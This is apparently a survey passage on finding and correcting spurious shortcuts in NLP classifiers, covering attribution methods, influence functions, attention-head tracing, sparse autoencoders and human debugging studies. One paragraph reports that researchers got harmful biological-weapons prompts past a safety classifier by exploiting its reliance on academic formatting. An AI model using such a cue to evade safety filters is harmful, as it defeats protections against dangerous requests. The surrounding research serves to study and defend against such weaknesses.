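Bastings and colleagues repeated this with two datasets of film reviews and one of toxic comments. They used shortcuts of one word, and of two words in either a fixed order or any order. The table gives the range of precision across the datasets. The baseline for integrated gradients is the marker for a masked word in BERT and the marker for an unknown word in the LSTM.

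| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, two words | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.38–0.45 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

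No method was best for both models. The L2 norm was nearly perfect for BERT, but for the LSTM it had a precision of about 0.5 on two-word shortcuts, the score a method would get if it usually found one word and missed the other. Gradient times input was perfect for one-word shortcuts in the LSTM but poor for them in BERT. The researchers suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because its layers add to the existing vectors instead of replacing them.

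Small choices also made a large difference. Using the mean of the gradient's components instead of the gradient's length lowered precision on BERT from 0.99 to 0.41 for one-word shortcuts, probably because positive and negative components cancel out. Another study from about the same time found planted words in only 12 to 13% of cases, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to its use of the mean. LIME did better with 1,000 copies than with 100, and usually did better when it replaced words with the unknown-word marker than with the mask marker.

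These results come from a single training run of each model, and the shortcuts were unusually easy to recognise. A person who sees "zeroa" at the top of a list will know something is wrong. In real data the top word may be "not" or "sleeping", and the method doesn't show whether the model used it properly. High precision is therefore necessary but not sufficient for finding an unknown shortcut.

Highlighting words also works poorly when a cue depends on many words together. For example, an NLI model might answer "entailment" because most of the hypothesis repeats the premise. Each repeated word then contributes a little, and a reader who sees a dozen highlighted words might not guess that overlap is the reason.

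### Influence functions

Instance attribution scores the training examples instead of the words. It can expose overlap or length as a cue because a person can see what the most influential examples have in common. Ideally, one would measure an example's influence by removing it, retraining the model and seeing how the prediction changes. Retraining for every example would take far too long, so *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a method from statistics that estimates the result without retraining.

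Let $R(\theta)$ be the average training loss and $\hat\theta$ the parameters that minimise it. Give one training example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, so that training now minimises $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$. The gradient is zero at the new minimum $\theta_\epsilon$:

$$\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

The gradient of $R$ was also zero at the old minimum. For a small change in the parameters, it is therefore approximately $H(\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Substituting this and solving for the change gives

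$$\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta \approx -\epsilon H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

Multiplying the change in the parameters by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the change in that loss. With the sign chosen so that helpful training examples score above zero, the influence of $z$ is

$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta).$$

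Removing $z$ from a training set of $n$ examples corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, so it should raise the test loss by about $I/n$. Researchers can explain a model's prediction, rather than its performance, by calculating the test loss with the model's own answer as the label, even if that answer is wrong.

The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. If the loss curves steeply in some direction, moving the parameters that way would sharply raise the loss on the other examples, so a single example has little effect there. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the same pair of gradients counts 100 times as much in the second. Koh and Liang showed why the inverse Hessian matters with a simple classifier of handwritten 1s and 7s. Many training images of a 7 made it harder for the model to recognise a given 7, but without the inverse Hessian, all of them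 appeared to help.

On a simple classifier of all ten digits, the estimates closely matched the results of removing examples and retraining. Applying the method to a model like BERT is harder. The derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, but BERT's loss has many valleys and researchers often stop training early. The Hessian of a model with 100 million parameters would also have $10^{16}$ entries. Koh and Liang avoid building or inverting it by directly approximating $H^{-1} \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)$, the product of its inverse and the test gradient, but this is still slow.

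### Gradient product and gradient cosine

A cheaper method leaves out the Hessian. During training, a step of size $\eta$ on example $z$ changes the parameters by $-\eta \nabla L(z, \theta)$, which lowers the test loss by about $\eta\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta) \cdot \nabla L(z, \theta)$. Han and Tsvetkov describe a method by Pruthi and colleagues that adds up these products over copies of the model saved after each pass through the data, with parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$:

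$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla L(z, \theta_j) \cdot \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta_j).$$

This gradient product needs only first derivatives and doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum. However, a few unusual training examples with very large gradients can dominate it, as they can dominate influence functions, and the same outliers then appear as the explanation of many different predictions. Gradient cosine removes the effect of size by dividing by the lengths of both gradients:

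$$I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \frac{\nabla L(z, \theta) \cdot \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta)}{\|\nabla L(z, \theta)\| \, \|\nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \theta)\|}.$$

For example, let the test gradient be $(1, 0)$. An outlier with the gradient $(5, 12)$ has a dot product of 5 and a cosine of $5/13 \approx 0.38$. An ordinary example with the gradient $(1, 0)$ has a dot product of 1 and a cosine of 1. The cosine ranks the ordinary example first because its gradient and the test gradient point in the same direction.

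Both methods that need less computation drop the term that Koh and Liang found necessary in their test with 1s and 7s. Their scores measure how similarly two examples push the parameters and don't estimate what would happen if someone removed an example and retrained. That may be enough to detect a shortcut, as Han and Tsvetkov showed by planting one. They trained BERT to separate short texts from long ones, with a token A at the start of 90% of the short texts and 10% of the long ones, and a token B at the start of the rest. If BERT used only length, long training texts should have had similar influence on a long text whatever their first token. For a typical long text that began with B, the long training texts that also began with B had cosine scores 0.15 higher on average than those that began with A. Han and Tsvetkov then used such differences to correct the model during training.

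### What influential examples revealed about NLI

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, tested influence functions on BERT. To reduce computation, they fine-tuned only its last four layers, on 10,000 sentiment examples and 10,000 pairs from MultiNLI. They also merged the neutral and contradiction labels into "non-entailment". Scoring the training examples for a single test input still took about ten minutes on one graphics card.

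The researchers first checked the scores by removing the most helpful 10% of training examples for each test input and retraining the model. Its confidence in its original prediction fell by an average of 6.0% for sentiment and 11.6% for NLI. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7% for sentiment and hardly changed it for NLI. The scores therefore identified examples that mattered as a group, although the test doesn't validate each example's exact score.

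One test pair from HANS, the dataset built to expose shortcuts based on shared words, was "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and "The secretary encouraged the manager". BERT correctly predicted entailment. The main training examples for and against this prediction had little in common with the test pair except that the two sentences in each pair shared many words. One of the strongest examples in favor was "Because you're having fun" paired with itself. Another paired "Do it now, think 'bout it later" with "Don't think about it now, just do it". If BERT had learned how passive sentences work, one might expect the most influential pairs to include other passives.

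To measure this pattern, the researchers calculated the share of overlapping words in each training pair and fitted a curve to it:

$$\text{overlap} = aI^2 + bI + c,$$

where $I$ is the pair's influence on the test prediction. If $a$ is positive, overlap is highest among the pairs with strong influence in either direction. For HANS pairs, $a$ averaged 0.0033 both when BERT predicted entailment and when it predicted non-entailment. BERT seems to have responded to the overlap even when it didn't give the answer that overlap suggests, which its predictions alone could not reveal. For 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs, the average was only 0.00065.

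They also negated the hypotheses of HANS entailments, changing "The lawyers saw the professor" to "The lawyers did not see the professor". They then fitted the same kind of curve to the presence of negation in the training pairs.

| Test pairs | $a$ for overlap | $a$ for negation |
|---|---|---|
| Original entailments | 0.00305 | −0.00113 |
| The same pairs with a negated hypothesis | 0.00053 | 0.00027 |

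Training pairs with a negation gained influence, and overlap lost most of its importance. Han and colleagues interpret this as two cues competing within one prediction.

The evidence suggests a shortcut but is not conclusive. Every HANS hypothesis consists entirely of words from its premise, so training pairs that resemble HANS pairs will tend to have high word overlap too, even for a model that compares sentences properly. Negation also affects the correct answer, so a sound model should react to it. The researchers say a pattern among the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that a model exploits a cue. They used only 30 HANS pairs in most of these comparisons.

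Influence functions and word scores agreed for sentiment but not for NLI. When Han and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring word from a sentiment example, 72.0% of its top 1% most influential training examples stayed the same, compared with 89.1% when they deleted a word with a middling score. In NLI, deleting the word that counted most against the prediction changed the set of influential examples more than deleting the word that most supported it. They suggest that word scores don't suit a task that depends on how words combine. But they calculated the scores with gradient times input, which later did badly on BERT even with planted one-word shortcuts, so part of the disagreement may come from a poor choice of method.

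Someone also has to notice the pattern before anyone can measure it. Ravuru and Srivastava partly automate this step with a language model that takes batches of training texts without their labels and generates candidate patterns that the task doesn't require. These patterns can concern words, structure or relations between parts of the input, so overlap could be among them. Each candidate comes with a short program that checks whether a text has the pattern, which makes it possible to test the candidate on the whole dataset. Patterns that the language model doesn't generate remain untested.

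### Attention heads that process a shortcut

Researchers can also trace a shortcut through a model's internal components. Eshuijs and colleagues, who planted actors' names in film reviews, wanted to know which parts of GPT-2 used them. The model answered "A" for a negative review and "B" for a positive one. Before converting its scores into probabilities, GPT-2 multiplies its final vector by one weight vector per possible answer, $W_A$ and $W_B$. The effect of any internal vector $z$ on the choice is therefore roughly

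$$LD(z) = z \cdot (W_A - W_B),$$

which is positive if $z$ pushes the model towards "negative".

Researchers copied the output of one component at a time from a run with a neutral name into a run with the "negative" actor, and measured how much this changed the prediction. Of GPT-2's 144 attention heads, one in the last layer had by far the largest direct effect, followed by two in the layer before. The head in the last layer also gave more attention to the planted name than to a random one. Attention was informative here because the researchers had also measured the head's effect on the prediction by intervening on it.

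Switching off heads that strongly favoured one label further tested their role in the shortcut. Planted names that conflicted with the sentiment had lowered accuracy by an average of about 30 points, but without these heads they lowered it by only 6. Accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than one point, so the heads did little else that the task required. The shortcut still had some effect, as negative reviews with the "positive" actor reached 61.8% accuracy, compared with 73.1% with their original names. Eshuijs and colleagues note that later heads can compensate for missing ones.

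They turned these findings into a method for scoring words. For each head $h$ with a strong effect on the label, let $A_i^h$ be its attention from the final position to token $i$, $x_i^h$ the vector it reads there, and $W^h$ the matrix it applies to that vector. The score of the token is

$$s_i = \sum_h A_i^h \cdot LD(x_i^h W^h),$$

the evidence for a label that the heads find at the token, multiplied by how much of it they move to the final position. The calculation takes one run of the model, whereas their version of LIME took 3,000.

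One comparison measured how well each method's scores separated planted names from random names in the same reviews. The new method and LIME both did better than integrated gradients. The new method also left a wider gap between the two groups of scores, which would make it easier to choose a cut-off without knowing the shortcut. These planted names are a more realistic test than "zeroa" and "onea", because they look like ordinary text. In another version of the experiment, each name occurred in only 0.1% of the training reviews, and 80% of those had the expected label. A name still lowered accuracy by 4 points when its expected label conflicted with the review's sentiment.

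The method also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Earlier researchers had found that BERT classifiers largely ignore the text of a film review if it contains a rating, such as "3 out of 10". In ordinary reviews, the new method was better than LIME and integrated gradients at identifying ratings such as "4/10". It gave a higher score to "10" than to "4", presumably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can identify the rating only at the second number.

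The method can also give misleading scores because the model processes text from left to right. If the model has correctly combined the information in a whole sentence, it may store the result at the full stop, which would then get a high score although it contributed nothing itself. The experiments covered only one kind of shortcut in a small model from 2019. A cue such as word overlap could be much harder to trace because it has no single position from which a few heads could collect it.

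### Sparse autoencoders

Tracing heads works best when researchers already have a cue in mind. Sparse autoencoders could help them find cues they have not thought of. A single number inside a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, so reading it directly reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the model's internal vector $x$ as a much longer list of features $f$, most of which are zero for any given text:

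$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \hat{x} = W_2 f + b_2.$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

so the features have to reconstruct the original vector while as few as possible are active. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to give it a name, such as "legal language" or "negation".

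The clearest success concerns a classifier of prompts about biological weapons, described in *AudioSAE* (2026). Bricken and colleagues trained it in 2024 on the features of a sparse autoencoder, and found that it used a feature for academic formatting as a sign that a prompt was harmless. They could get harmful prompts past the classifier by exploiting this feature. Switching the feature off made the classifier less accurate, as expected if formatting was correlated with harmless prompts in the data. The result is useful because nobody had planted the cue and people could recognise what the feature meant.

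*AudioSAE* also cites a less favourable result, a 2025 study in which the features had no advantage over linear probes of the model's internal vectors in several classification tasks. The features could still be better for finding shortcuts, since a probe can be just as accurate without naming the features it uses. But people can't assume that the features contain better information.

The names given to features can also be wrong. Researchers often search for features by comparing two sets of texts, such as texts with and without step-by-step reasoning, and choosing the features that are more active in one set. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) reports that many features chosen this way respond to the wording that accompanies reasoning rather than to the reasoning itself. The paper suggests that this follows from the training objective. If a complex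 behaviour always comes with a simple, recurring cue, an autoencoder can represent the cue with one feature and lose the rest of the behaviour, which is spread over many parts of the vector. Autoencoders might therefore be quite good at isolating surface cues, but labelling such a feature "reasoning" confuses a cue with the behaviour it accompanies, as a model does when it treats the word "not" as a sign of contradiction.

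*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that when researchers compare thousands of features with a label, many will appear related to it by chance, just as when they test every word in a dataset. The paper proposes a statistical procedure to limit the share of false discoveries. A feature that passes may still accompany the model's decision without affecting it, so researchers also need to change the feature and see whether the prediction changes, as Bricken and colleagues did.

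## What have people done with the explanations?

Most interpretation methods produce explanations that a person reads to decide whether to trust the model or how to repair it. People have done both successfully in experiments, mostly with simple text classifiers whose mistakes were easy to recognise. They do much worse when nobody has told them what kind of cue to look for.

### Repairing a 20 Newsgroups classifier

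The best-known experiment is in Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, a method that scores words by hiding random selections of them. They trained a support vector machine, a simpler classifier than a deep network, to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The messages came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of about 20,000 posts to 20 online discussion groups. The classifier was right on 94.0% of the held-out messages.

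LIME's explanations gave high scores to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those messages were about atheism. Removing the message headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

To measure accuracy outside the newsgroups, the researchers collected 819 web pages about each subject. They also removed many of the misleading words from the training data by hand and trained a second classifier on the cleaned data.

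| Training data | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned by hand | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse of the two classifiers has the higher held-out accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues showed crowd workers explanations from both classifiers side by side and asked which would do better in the real world. Each worker saw six documents, with up to six words highlighted in each. The workers knew a little about religion but were not experts in machine learning. They identified the better classifier well with every method tested, and did best when they saw LIME explanations for documents that an algorithm had selected.

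The algorithm looks for a small set of documents whose explanations cover the most important words. Let $W_{ij}$ be the size of the score of word $j$ in the explanation of document $i$. The importance of a word and the value of a set of documents $V$ are

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}, \qquad c(V) = \sum_{j \text{ scored in } V} I_j.$$

A word that scores 0.5 in 40 explanations has an importance of $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$, compared with 0.7 for a word that scores 0.5 in only one. Each word counts once, so a second document with the same explanation adds nothing.

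Other workers then tried to repair the classifier trained on the original data. Each worker saw ten-word explanations of ten documents and marked the words the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted these words from the training data and retrained the classifier. Ten workers in the first round produced ten classifiers. Five new workers corrected each of these, which gave 50, and a third round gave 250.

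Average accuracy on the web pages started at 57.3% and rose with each round, although the workers didn't know that these pages existed. A worker spent 3.6 minutes on a round, so each final classifier took about 11 minutes of work. When the algorithm selected the documents, workers deleted an average of 200 words over the three rounds. They can't have seen more than 300, so they rejected at least two thirds of the words that LIME presented as reasons. Of the 200 words, 174 were each chosen by at least half of the workers.

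This repair worked because "Posting" is irrelevant to religion, so the classifier loses nothing useful without it. The same method would fail for the negation cue in NLI, because a model needs the word "not" to compare the sentences.

### Explanatory debugging

The idea of letting people correct a model's reasons is older than LIME. In *Explanatory Debugging* (2010), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues proposed a cycle in which a program shows the reasons for a prediction and the user edits them. They built AutoCoder, which learns to label parts of interview-like transcripts with categories such as "Seeking Information". Users could delete a reason or highlight words that should count towards a category.

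The researchers tested four versions of AutoCoder on 74 people who had no experience of machine learning. One version added details about the program's logic, such as which missing words had affected a prediction. Another added details about its output, such as its confidence in each category. A third included both, and the basic version had neither.

Only the version with details about the output produced a significant improvement. Its users' corrections raised the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, by an average of 18% over a program that learned only from their labels. The results ranged from a fall of 33% to a rise of 204%. With the other versions, many corrections did more harm than good. Users found the explanations about missing words especially confusing. So showing people more of a model's reasoning doesn't ensure that they will correct it well.

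*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) sets out rules for systems that explain their predictions and let users correct them. Explanations should be truthful and complete without overwhelming the user. Users should be able to act on an explanation, undo their changes and see the effect of each one, and the system should not ignore their feedback.

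They applied these rules in EluciDebug, a program that looks like an email reader and sorts messages into two folders. It uses Naive Bayes, the classifier that adds up evidence from individual words. A bar chart displays the words it uses, and users can add words, remove them or drag the bars up and down. Dragging a bar changes the probability of word $w$ in class $c$,

$$P(w \mid c) = \frac{p_{wc} + F_{wc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}},$$

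where $F_{wc}$ is the number of times the word occurs in that class and $p_{wc}$ is an extra count, normally 1, that prevents probabilities of zero. The user's adjustment raises or lowers this extra count.

For example, suppose the training data contains 50 different words and each class has 100 word occurrences in total. The word "goal" occurs twice in messages about hockey and never in messages about baseball. With the normal extra counts, it is three times as likely in hockey messages. If the user raises its extra count for hockey to 10, its probability becomes $12/159$ for hockey and stays at $1/150$ for baseball, so the ratio rises to about 11.

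In the experiment, 77 people spent 30 minutes training EluciDebug to separate hockey messages from baseball messages, again from 20 Newsgroups. The program started with ten labelled messages and ten words. Forty participants saw the explanations and could edit the words, while the other 37 could only label messages.

| | With explanations | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled (average) | 47 | 182 |
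| F1 with the program's limited word list | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The group with explanations removed an average of 7.4 of the program's ten starting words and added 34.5 others. Its classifiers were better when both groups' classifiers used a limited word list. But when the researchers retrained the classifiers on every word in the labelled messages, the group that had only labelled messages did better, because it had provided almost four times as many labels. It never outperformed the group with explanations when both had taken the same number of actions. Correcting a model's reasons therefore helps most when labels are scarce.

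Participants who were given explanations also scored 52% higher on a test of how the classifier worked. The test included words with no obvious connection to a topic that still affected the predictions, much like spurious cues. The comparison favors the explanations, though, because only that group also had a chart of the important words during the test.

### Disabling features in a neural network

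A neural network does not have a single weight for each word that a bar chart could show, so *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn et al., 2020) lets people judge the features the network has learned. The method mainly applies to convolutional networks, which detect short patterns of words. It summarises each feature as a cloud of words and phrases, and people choose which class the cloud fits. If their answer differs from the class the feature supports, or if the cloud fits no class, the developer can switch the feature off.

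The last layer of the network turns the vector of features $f$ into a score for each class:

$$\text{scores} = (W \odot Q) f + b.$$

$W$ contains the weights, $b$ is a constant for each class, and $\odot$ multiplies each weight by the matching entry of $Q$. All entries of $Q$ start at 1. Setting a feature's column in $Q$ to zero removes that feature's influence on every class. The developer then retrains the last layer on the original data, leaving the feature detectors unchanged, so that the remaining features can compensate.

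People judge each feature once instead of reading explanations of many separate predictions. But a word cloud doesn't show whether the network uses a word such as "not" properly.

### The state of the field in 2021

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviewed 15 studies in which people used explanations to correct a language model. In each study, researchers showed people explanations, collected their feedback, and used it to update the model. An update can change the model's parameters directly, as in EluciDebug. It can also change the training data, as when Ribeiro and colleagues deleted words, or the training process, as in FIND. No study had tested which kind of update suits which task or model.

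The evidence came from a narrow range of problems. Thirteen of the 15 studies included the classification of single texts, and five used 20 Newsgroups. Only one dealt with NLI, and only two used pre-trained language models (BERT and RoBERTa), although such models already dominated the field. Four studies had no human participants and simulated the feedback with a program that knew the right answers. Such simulations can test the update step, but not whether people would recognise the problem.

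Single-text classification is popular because untrained people can easily say whether a word belongs to a topic. More complex tasks need richer feedback. Zylberajch and colleagues, working with BERT on NLI, asked people to rate the relevance of the training examples that had most influenced a prediction. Yao and colleagues had people explain a hate speech classifier's mistakes in terms of word combinations. A person could state that "dumb" directly before a hateful word should make both words count more. People can describe problems this way that they couldn't describe by deleting words, but it requires more skill.

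According to the survey, when people give feedback, they are also poor at adjusting numerical weights and tend to correct only the few features that differ most from their expectations. FIND accordingly worked better for obvious problems, such as gender bias in abusive language detection, than for a sentiment classifier that had to handle reviews of a new type of product. A series of local corrections can also make the model worse overall, so Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend combining feedback from several people and letting them check the feedback before the update.

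### Visual tools for developers

Developers often work without explanations. *A Unified Understanding of Deep NLP Models for Text Classification* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 38 people who built language models, most of whom had used BERT or a similar model. To understand and debug a model, 89.5% looked at its training loss, while 34.2% used tools designed for understanding models. Most (78.9%) said existing tools made it hard to find problems in the training data, such as wrong labels.

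Li and colleagues built DeepNLPVis for these developers. It estimates how much information about each input word remains in each layer of a network, and the measure works on different types of model. A developer can start with an overview of the classes the model confuses, pick a suspicious example, and follow its words through the layers to see which ones combine into phrases. One expert wanted to know whether a model judges a long sentence by the relations between its words or "simply by counting positive and negative words", which would be a shortcut.

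The researchers report two case studies in which users found problems in the training examples and the design of the models, then made improvements. Case studies like these show that a tool can be useful, but not whether developers would have found the same problems without it.

Chan, Amini and El-Assady (2023), in *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?*, built a dashboard for finding shortcuts in NLI. It starts from examples in SNLI that seem to contradict a pattern. These are examples whose internal representation in RoBERTa is close to those of examples with a different label, and whose correct label was hard for RoBERTa to learn. To measure difficulty, they saved the model at six points during training and recorded the average probability it gave the correct label and how much this probability varied. Because hard examples are often mislabelled, they kept only those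 on which at least 75% of the annotators agreed.

The dashboard shows the chosen example next to similar ones with the same label and with other labels. The user can look for what they have in common and form an idea of the shortcut. GPT-3 then suggests new examples that break the pattern, and the user revises them until they are difficult for the NLI model. The table lists three patterns Chan and colleagues found, each with an example the model got wrong.

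| Possible shortcut | Premise and hypothesis | Correct label | Model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related sentences mean entailment | People are walking towards something, mostly with backpacks. / They are moving towards something that requires a backpack. | Neutral | Entailment |
| An extra detail means neutral | "A man wearing only red pants does a trick on a ladder." / "The man is wearing a black shirt." | Contradiction | Neutral |
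| Wrestlers are men | "A wrestler is jumping off of the ring to hit his competitor." / "Two men are competing in a wrestling match." | Neutral | Entailment |

The first two patterns would be hard to find by counting words because they concern the relation between the sentences. The dashboard also exposed labelling errors. For example, the hypothesis "a bird was on rocks" appeared with two unrelated premises, labelled once as a contradiction and once as an entailment.

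These are plausible shortcuts, but single mistakes don't prove that a model uses them. In the wrestling example, the word "his" shows that one wrestler is a man, so the model might have used that word as well as a stereotype. Chan and colleagues also tested a model trained on WaNLI, a dataset designed to make NLI models more robust. The model scored only about 30% on a small set of examples made with the dashboard. Users had revised them to be difficult, so the score doesn't show how often the model would fail on ordinary text.

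Chan and colleagues were themselves the users in this investigation. They knew the research on NLI shortcuts and were looking for more. A developer without that background might see the same groups of sentences and notice nothing wrong.

### Do people notice a cue they do not suspect?

In an experiment with images, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether people could discover a shortcut on their own. They trained a classifier on 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. The classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky, and its other eight predictions were correct.

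| | Before seeing explanations | After seeing explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations highlighted the snow and clearly helped. However, the two mistakes were already a strong clue, and the researchers asked the students how the classifier told the animals apart. All the students saw the same pictures twice, so some might have noticed the snow the second time even without an explanation.

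A larger study had a much less favourable result. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked 200 people to judge classifiers of dog breeds. About half the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers created faulty classifiers by adding a cue to the training pictures of one class. The cue was a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, depending on the experiment.

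The researchers confirmed the fault by adding the cue to pictures that the classifier had not assigned to that class. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the cue switched more than 85% of these pictures to the class, and as sound if every cue switched fewer than 10%. They warned one group of participants about possible spurious cues but not the other. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

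Some participants saw heatmaps from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture. Others saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user defines with example pictures. A third explanation listed the most influential training pictures, and a control condition showed only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
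|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that no method was effective for people without a warning, since none led them to clearly reject the faulty models. Even among people who had received a warning, only those using TCAV clearly rejected them. Judging by the ratings, the explanations may still have raised some doubts in people without a warning. Those who saw any kind of explanation gave the faulty models a median of 3, compared with 4 for those who saw none, and the researchers mark these differences as statistically significant. People who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations also rated the faulty models lower than the sound ones. But a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and would stop hardly anyone from using the model.

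The heatmaps could also wrongly suggest that a model used the tag. The researchers compared heatmaps for dog pictures containing the tag with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag, using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. Across four gradient methods, the similarity was 0.71 to 0.88 for the faulty model, which used the tag, and 0.73 to 0.81 for the sound one, which ignored it. The tag stood out almost as much in the sound model's heatmaps, so someone who noticed it could not conclude that the model used it. For the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.29 to 0.35 in the faulty model.

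These figures don't apply directly to text. A highlighted word has a meaning, so someone who sees "Posting" listed as a reason for a judgement about religion may notice the problem without any warning. But "not" would look normal in an explanation of an NLI prediction, and cues such as length and word overlap are as hard to highlight as a blurred background.

One limitation does apply to text: an explanation can reveal a cue directly only if the input contains it. If a cue occurs in a share $f$ of texts and a person reads explanations of $B$ texts chosen at random, the chance of seeing the cue at least once is

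$$1 - (1-f)^B.$$

A person who reads explanations of ten randomly chosen newsgroup messages has a 92% chance of encountering "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the messages. The chance is 3% for the actors' names that Eshuijs and colleagues planted in about 0.3% of film reviews. A person would have to read nearly 1,000 explanations to raise it to 95%, and would still have to recognise the name as a problem. The algorithm that Ribeiro and colleagues used to select documents may not help much, since it gives less importance to words that appear in few explanations.

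### Trusting explanations too much

People who find nothing wrong in a few explanations may trust a model more than they should. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cite a 2016 study by Stumpf and colleagues in which more detailed explanations could lead users to agree with incorrect predictions. In a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, some users trusted explanations they didn't fully understand because the tools were public, widely used and produced attractive pictures. AutoCoder's users reacted similarly to its display of confidence, and one wrote, "I felt like I HAD to agree with the program."

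Explanations can also reduce trust. The survey describes experiments in which people trusted a poor model less after seeing its reasons, and one in which trust fell because the reasons were wrong, even though the predictions were correct. Lower trust is desirable when the explanation exposes a real fault. An explanation that leaves out the spurious cue could instead increase trust.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people all the internal details of simple models that predicted house prices made them worse at detecting the models' mistakes, probably because there was too much to take in. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest showing less at first and letting people ask for more. They also consider it safer for developers or subject experts to check the explanations than for end users to do so, although some problems can be found only with users' help.

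Even a faithful explanation can mislead people if they generalise from it. *ExSum* (2022) points out that people usually read explanations to learn how the model behaves in general, such as whether it discriminates against a group, rather than to learn about one input. After seeing that some strongly emotional words have high scores in a sentiment classifier, they conclude that all such words do. The paper proposes making these general conclusions explicit, which would help with shortcuts because a statement about all emotional words, unlike a vague impression, can be checked on many texts.

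Whether someone trusts a model can depend on which of its predictions they see explained. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) applied LIME to a Naive Bayes classifier that separated newsgroup messages about electronics from messages about cryptography with 92.1% accuracy. For one message, the highest-scoring words were "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", which, according to the paper, made the model seem very credible. For another message, the words were uninformative, so someone who saw only that explanation would probably not trust the classifier.

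Even the credible explanation may have shown a model relying on a spurious cue. Sternlight is a surname and Netcom was an internet provider, so two of the three words could have identified a frequent poster instead of the subject of the message. Ribeiro and colleagues had found the same kind of cue in the messages about religion.

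## Can interpretations correct a model automatically?

Interpretations can correct a model while it trains, but in most of the successful experiments a person first had to name the spurious cue. The usual method adds a penalty to the training loss when an interpretation shows that the model relies on that cue. Some newer methods also search for the cues automatically, with mixed results.

Han and Tsvetkov's claim that this use of interpretations was underexplored in 2021 is only partly right. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) lists work from as early as 2004 that trained models on human explanations. In the most common approach, people mark the words that matter in each example, and training penalises the model if its feature attributions differ from these marks. In a 2007 study, marking words took annotators twice as long as giving a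 label alone. Han and Tsvetkov cite some of this earlier work. Their new contribution was to correct a model through instance attribution, which scores training examples instead of words.

### Penalising feature attributions

If people already know the cue, they only need to mark what the model should ignore. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, set $A_{nd}$ to 1 if input $d$ should be irrelevant to example $n$, and to 0 otherwise. They then trained a network to minimise

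$$\text{ordinary loss} + \lambda \sum_n \sum_d \left( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^2,$$

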